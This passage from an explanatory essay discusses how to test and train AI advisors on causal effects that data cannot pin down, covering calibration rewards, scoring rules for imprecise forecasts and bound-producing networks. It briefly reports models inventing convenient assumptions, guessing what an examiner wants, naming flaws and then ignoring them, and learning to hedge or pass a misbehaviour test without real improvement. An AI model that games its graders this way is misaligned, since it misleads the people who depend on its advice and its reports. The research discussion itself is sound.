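The exams with artificial worlds give an agent that reports bounds on an unidentifiable effect the same mark as one that invents a number. An agent given the running example's records, including the randomised invitation, would score nothing for reporting that the effect lies between −18 and +42 points, and full marks for an empty answer. But a health authority that wants an average gain of at least 50 points could use the bounds to decide against the treatment, which it could not do with an empty answer.

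Leban and colleagues chose this rule deliberately, and they acknowledge that abstention scores show whether an agent adopts the exam's standard of identification and that other analyses would be defensible. The rule keeps grading simple because every answer either abstains or doesn't. Under this rule, GPT-6 Astra's record shows how well it recognises the problem, but not what it would advise next.

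Artificial worlds could support a fuller test. Their designers know the graph and the exact distribution of the data, so for many worlds they could calculate the sharp bounds with a linear program, as Bellot's software does. An agent would lose marks if its interval left out values consistent with the graph and data, or if it was much wider than the sharp bounds.

Grading the decision is harder, because the same records can come from a world where the treatment helps and one where it harms. If recommendations were scored by the true effect in the simulated world, an agent that always recommended treatment would score well if the designers happened to create mostly helpful treatments. A fairer grade would use the recommendation's largest regret across all worlds consistent with the data. The question would have to specify minimax regret in advance, because otherwise an agent that used maximin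 would lose marks for a difference in values.

CausalReasoningBenchmark, which Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis released in February 2026, uses real data sets. According to Leban and colleagues, it grades an agent's plan for identifying an effect separately from its numerical estimate, including the standard error and how far the confidence interval overlaps the reference one. Analysts need these skills with real data, but the answer key comes from earlier analyses because nobody has observed the true effect. If such a test had existed in 2000 and included the Nurses' Health Study, an agent would have received full marks for finding that hormone therapy protected women's hearts.

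### Finding credible assumptions

Dominitz and Manski's first argument about AI was that no amount of computing power can recover an outcome missing from the data. This principle is built into the exams, since their answer key marks abstention as correct in exactly those cases. GPT-6 Astra's results show that a current system can apply the principle reliably, at least when a story spells out the causes. Doing so is better than assuming that missing cases resemble observed ones, which Dominitz and Manski criticised.

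Their second argument was a forecast that AI would be no better than people at finding credible assumptions. Neither kind of test shows whether this is right. In the artificial worlds, the story supplies the assumptions, and the agent only has to work out what follows from them. The exam results include no human analysts, so they cannot show whether an epidemiologist would have made the instrument mistake less often than the agents did.

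The agents' reasoning provides some indirect, mixed evidence. Opus invented a convenient assumption and Kimi K2.6 favored the answer it predicted an examiner would want, both of which people also do. Gemini questioned its first claim and found a detail in the story that ruled out the convenient assumption, as a careful human reviewer might.

A system could also avoid the problem by collecting new data. Leban and colleagues mention two benchmarks, CausalGame and CausaLab, in which agents choose their own experiments in a simulated setting instead of analysing a fixed table. An AI advisor that does this well could be more useful than one that can only abstain when the data cannot answer the question.

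Researchers could test the forecast directly with trials that have not yet reported, since neither the models nor the people tested could have already seen the results. They would give models and human epidemiologists the existing observational studies of the same treatment, and ask each to set a limit on hidden confounding and give the resulting range for the average effect. When the trial reported, they could check whose ranges contained the result and whose were narrowest.

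## Training an advisor when the true answer is never revealed

Most of the agents in those exams often claimed that the data could determine an effect when it could not. Developers could try to train this out of them, but the usual ways of teaching a model to state its confidence compare each answer with the correct one, and no one can observe the true values of the missing averages a and b.

### Rewarding honest confidence

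Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question many times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know", and the same answer earns the same reward whether the model states it confidently or hesitantly.

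Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misplaced confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected penalty is

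p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

and this is smallest when q equals p.

Damani and colleagues also prove that the penalty gives the model no incentive to give worse answers. If a model has probability p of being right and states p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Some other proper scoring rules do create an incentive to give worse answers. One is the logarithmic score, whose penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With that penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and states 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could get 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

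They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions, many of which lacked some of the information needed to answer them. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. With a reward for correctness alone, the model was right 63.0% of the time and its calibration error was 0.37, about what it would get by always claiming certainty. With the Brier penalty, it was right 62.1% of the time and its error was 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the penalty reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.21, which was still seven times the error on the kind of question it was trained on.

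*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with the Brier score but without reinforcement learning. When the model is about to write its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, it gives each of the 101 options a probability. ConfTuner calculates the Brier penalty for each option, weights it by that probability, and adjusts the model to reduce the total. The expected total is lowest if the model always picks the number closest to its true chance of being right. On questions like those in training, calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model.

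Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) extended these methods in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They used a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the formula above written out. Calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.05. They also trained a model to insert a marker of uncertainty while it was still reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and nothing with it. If the marker does not affect the answer, inserting it raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is below 57%. The share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%.

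Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to list three possible diagnoses for a patient, with a confidence for each. The three included an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained to give only one. But teaching a model to consider alternatives can make its best guess worse. The first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

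Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a more basic weakness. Even before this kind of training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than one response in twenty. Reinforcement learning gives feedback only on the confidence values a model states, so these low values receive hardly any. After training with the Brier penalty, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

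Wang and colleagues' remedy is to begin with examples that cover the whole range of confidence. Each example's target confidence is halfway between the share of attempts in which the model solves the question and the result of that attempt, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right attempts get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, so the average target over all attempts is 60%. They report that this improved calibration for all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried.

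### Two worlds with the same reward

All these methods need someone to know which answers were right. Suppose a developer wants to train a model to state the average treatment effect in the running example. The no-assumption bounds come from two extreme worlds, one with an effect of −0.42 (a = 1 and b = 0) and one with an effect of 0.58 (a = 0 and b = 1). Both worlds produce exactly the same records as the running example.

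A reward computed from these records depends only on the report and the records. The records have the same distribution in both worlds, so each report earns the same expected reward in both. Training will therefore favour the same report in both, however many records it uses and however long it runs. Any single number is at least 50 points from the truth in one of the two worlds.

Developers face the same problem when they train AI systems to act. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) examines which of a model's actions deserve credit for its success. In one example, a hidden coin toss decides which of two actions the model takes, and every attempt succeeds. The first action may always work while the second works only when the coin selects it, or the reverse may be true. Choosing the first action over the second raises the chance of success by ½ in one case and lowers it by ½ in the other, but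 the logs are identical.

A developer could take the missing answers from published analyses, but the model would then learn to predict what analysts had concluded. Simulated worlds seem better, because their designer knows a and b. Suppose a designer draws both evenly from 0 to 100%. The treatment then helps in 63% of the worlds that match the running example's records. Training with the Brier penalty would teach the model to state 63% confidence that the treatment helps, and the model would be perfectly calibrated on the designer's test.

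Another designer might include only worlds in which takers would do at least as well as non-takers under either option, and draw *a* evenly from 50 to 100% and *b* evenly from 0 to 70%. The treatment helps in 24% of these worlds, so the same training would teach the model to output 24%. Either figure given to a patient would reflect the designer's opinion about *a* and *b*.

### Agreement among models

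It is tempting to ask many models and use the majority answer as the key. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show how little agreement reveals by itself. Suppose several models answer a large set of yes-or-no questions, and let θ be the unknown share of questions whose true answer is yes. Every pattern of answers, such as "all the models said yes", must satisfy

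how common the pattern is overall = (1 − θ) × how common it is when the truth is no + θ × how common it is when the truth is yes

If each pattern is equally common in both cases, the equation holds for every θ from 0 to 1. So we cannot rule out from the answers alone that they are unrelated to the truth, even if all the models always agree. Asking more models does not help. Assuming that models say yes at least as often when yes is right as when it is wrong does not help either, because "at least as often" includes "equally often".

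Outside evidence about the models' errors does narrow the range. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 texts that experts had already judged to be toxic or not. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the texts. It caught 79.5% of the toxic ones and correctly passed 87.1% of the others. An analyst who knew that its success rates were at least this high could reason as follows:

- The toxic share is at most 0.562/0.795, or 70.7%, because otherwise GPT-4 would have flagged more texts.
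- The toxic share is at least (0.562 + 0.871 − 1)/0.871, or 49.7%, because otherwise false alarms could not account for the rest of the flags.

The experts' figure was 65%. Adding the answers of two less accurate models did not narrow the range. Keeping only the number of votes for each text, and not which model cast them, widened the range to between 34.8% and 73.1%.

In the running example, nobody can measure the models' error rates directly, because nobody knows the right answer to this question or to others like it. Developers could measure them on questions that trials later settled, but that helps only if the models are about as reliable on questions no trial has settled. Rewarding agreement would also reinforce any assumption the models share, for example that takers and non-takers are alike.

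### Scoring a set of probabilities

A model could avoid false precision by giving an imprecise forecast, which is a set of probabilities instead of one. For example, the forecast might be that an untreated person would have had a 40 to 85% chance of recovering with the treatment. Designing rewards that encourage honest imprecise forecasts is hard even when the outcome later becomes known.

Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues published an impossibility result on this in 2012, and others followed. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, give a short version. They call a scoring rule proper if, under every probability in the forecaster's set, the honest report scores at least as well on average as any other. The rule is strictly proper if the honest report also does better under at least one of those probabilities. They prove that no strictly proper rule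 exists, and that a rule can be proper only by giving all forecasts the same score. For a yes-or-no outcome, the idea is:

1. Consider a forecaster who knows nothing, so that the set contains every probability from 0 to 1. A proper rule must make "I don't know" score at least as well as "70%" whatever the true chance is, including when it is 70%.
2. Now consider a forecaster who is sure that the chance is 70%. A proper rule must make "70%" score at least as well as "I don't know" when the chance is 70%.
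3. The two reports must therefore tie when the chance is 70%. A strictly proper rule would need "70%" to come out ahead there, so no such rule can exist.
4. The difference between the two average scores is a straight line when plotted against the true chance. By step 1 it never goes below zero, and by step 3 it touches zero at 70%. Only a flat line can do both, so the two reports always get the same score.

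The argument applies to any forecast that leaves both outcomes possible. A developer using a proper rule would therefore reward a careful range no more than an answer of "I don't know". Under any other rule, some forecasters could score better by misreporting, given at least one of the probabilities they consider possible. Singh and colleagues cite a 2015 paper warning that the compromises can reward false precision.

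In their solution, the person who will use the forecast, such as a doctor, tells the forecaster in advance how they will turn a set of probabilities into a decision, for instance by assuming the worst. The doctor also promises the forecaster a share of the resulting benefit. An honest report then leads to the decision that is best by the doctor's rule, but other reports can do equally well. If the patient has a 50% chance of a good outcome without treatment, a doctor who assumes the worst will decide against treatment whether the forecaster reports the chance with treatment as "40%" or "40 to 85%", so the forecaster gains nothing by reporting the upper end.

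The doctor can fix this by announcing only that the decision will use a weighted average of the two ends, with weights drawn at random after the forecast. If the doctor pays according to the Brier score of that average, the forecaster has a reason to get both ends right, because either might get most of the weight. Singh and colleagues prove that such randomised rules are strictly proper, as long as every set of weights is possible and each probability would lead to a different best action.

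Their result shows that forecasters can be rewarded for admitting ignorance, but the reward depends on the outcome. Nobody will ever see whether an untreated person would have recovered with the treatment, so the doctor could never work out the payment.

### Rewarding what a program can calculate

The sharp bounds on the effect and the largest possible regret from each recommendation follow from the records and the stated assumptions. A program can calculate both, so a developer can reward a model for getting them right even though nobody can check the true effect. The impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because the program grades a calculation with a known answer rather than a belief about an unknown outcome.

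The reward should penalise bounds that are too wide or too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of numerical forecasting, explains that a model could get full marks for containing the truth by always predicting a range from minus infinity to plus infinity. Forecasters therefore use the interval score, which *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) describes as the length of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For 95% ranges, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) uses this version to score AI agents that carry out experiments.

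The interval score requires the truth. A developer could replace it with whichever value inside the sharp bounds would give the report its worst score. In the running example, if the hidden cause can change a person's odds of treatment by at most a factor of 2, the sharp bounds are −8 and +39 points. The penalties are then:

| Reported range | Width | Largest possible miss | Penalty: width + 40 × miss |
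|---|---|---|---|
| −8 to +39 (the sharp bounds) | 47 | 0 | 47 |
| −42 to +58 (ignores the limit of 2) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| −5 to +39 (slightly too narrow) | 44 | 3 | 164 |
| −100 to +100 (no information) | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| +14 to +26 (sampling error only) | 12 | 22 | 892 |
| Exactly +20 | 0 | 28 | 1,120 |

The sharp bounds get the lowest penalty with any multiplier above 2, but the choice of multiplier affects how the other ranges compare. With a multiplier of 40, a range that is 3 points too narrow gets a higher penalty than one that ignores the assumption. With a multiplier of 5, the narrow range would get 59 and the other 100, which seems fairer.

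Scoring against the truth in a simulated world would be less safe. If the simulated effect were +20, the ordinary interval score would penalize "+14 to +26" by 12 and the sharp bounds by 47. A designer whose simulated worlds mostly had effects near +20 would therefore train the model to be overconfident.

The model cannot compute the sharp bounds exactly from a sample of records. Adding a point of width at one end adds 1 to the penalty for width, but removes 40 from the penalty for missing if that end would otherwise have caused the largest miss. The model therefore does best by moving each end outward until the chance that it falls short is about 1 in 40. Agents need such an incentive because their 95% intervals usually missed the truth in the exams described earlier.

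The program can score recommendations by their largest regret, but if the reward used only that score, the model would learn to apply minimax regret to everyone, including patients who would rather follow maximin. Each training question should therefore name a criterion, and the program should score the answer by it.

The model must not choose its own assumptions under this reward, because it would assume that takers and non-takers are alike, report exactly +20, recommend treating everyone, and receive no penalty. Training would then produce the incredible certitude that Manski criticises. The developer could prevent this by subtracting the width of the sharp bounds and the smallest achievable regret from the penalty, so that a perfect answer scores zero under any assumption. The reward would then no longer favour strong assumptions, but it would also teach the model nothing about which assumptions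 are credible.

The problem that Wang and colleagues found would probably arise here too. A model that nearly always reports narrow ranges will seldom produce a wide one, so training will have few chances to reinforce wide ranges even when they score better. A sensible first step would be to train the model on worked examples with bounds of many different widths.

### A network that outputs bounds

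In August 2026, Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, described a neural network that learns to bound causal quantities from simulated worlds. Training works as follows:

1. A program draws a causal graph at random, which may include hidden causes, and then draws the shares of people who would respond in each possible way.
2. It generates a table of records from that world and calculates the true value of a causal quantity, such as the share who would recover if everyone took the treatment.
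3. The network receives the records and the question, and learns to spread probability over the possible values.
4. The lowest and highest values that receive any probability serve as the bounds.

This resembles the simulated training that led to 63% or 24% earlier, but it uses the result differently. As with any prior, data do not change the relative weights of worlds that would produce the same records. Bellot and Dhir prove that, as records accumulate, an ideal network's prediction approaches the designer's original mix of worlds, restricted to those consistent with the data. The shape of that prediction reflects the designer's choices, but its two ends are the sharp bounds if the designer gave every possible world some weight. A designer who left out worlds where b is above 70% or a is below 50% would get an upper bound of +20 points instead of +58.

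In tests with only a treatment and an outcome, the network's ranges had 99% coverage with 10 records and 100% with 50 or more. With 400 records, their average width was 0.63, the same as with an older sampling method. The network took 0.025 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for the older method.

A second test added an instrument and used 95% ranges. With 400 records, coverage was 98.5% and the average width was 0.47, versus 0.60 for the older method. Narrower ranges are not necessarily better here, because a 95% range can leave out worlds that are consistent with the data. In the running example, if a designer draws a and b evenly from 0 to 100%, the middle 95% of effects runs from −31 to +47 points, even with unlimited records. A patient who mistook that range for the bounds would miss 11 points at each end.

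These problems had two or three yes-or-no variables, and a linear program can solve them exactly. The network could save more time on larger graphs, where exact methods work less well, but its bounds would also be harder to check.

### Credible assumptions, hedging and transfer

A program can check that a limit of 2 gives a range of −8 to +39, but not whether 2 is a sensible limit. A developer could collect observational studies of questions that trials later settled, and reward the model for choosing the smallest limits whose ranges contain the trials' results. The model would then learn how strong hidden causes tend to be in the kinds of drug study that trials follow up, but not in studies of questions such as the death penalty.

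The model might also learn to hedge everything. If every training question had wide bounds, it could score well by giving wide bounds without looking at the data. Developers can counter this by including questions whose exact answers follow from the data and assumptions. If the effect is point-identified at +20, the range of −42 to +58 is 100 points too wide, which lowers the model's score. How much a model hedges will still depend on numbers the developer picks, such as the multiplier of 40 or the rewards that made an uncertainty marker worthwhile below 57%.

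Grading the wording of advice is riskier than grading numbers. If human or AI judges reward answers that mention hidden causes, a model may learn to mention them and then make the same recommendation as before. Models did something similar in the earlier tests, naming a flaw and then ignoring it in about half of their answers. *SciResearch-Eval* uses language-model judges only for a secondary measure, whether an agent names a hidden effect. Numerical grading can also encourage a model to guess what the grader wants, as Kimi K2.6 did when it chose the answer it predicted an examiner would expect. The model has less to guess when each question includes the assumptions to use, but patients will seldom include them in their questions.

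Good habits may not carry over from training to real conversations. Damani and colleagues' model was much less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions, even though these were also fairly ordinary and had known answers. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in how older Claude models behaved. Training on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better and cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

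Those experiments were about ethics rather than statistics, so they are only suggestive. Still, a developer should probably not rely on thousands of tables, each with a stated limit, because a patient's message contains neither a table nor a limit. Training could include conversations in which the model explains why the records cannot answer a question and what evidence would change its advice. The developer could then test the model on requests unlike those in training, such as a manager's question about whether a sales course worked, and compare its answers with bounds calculated from the manager's records.
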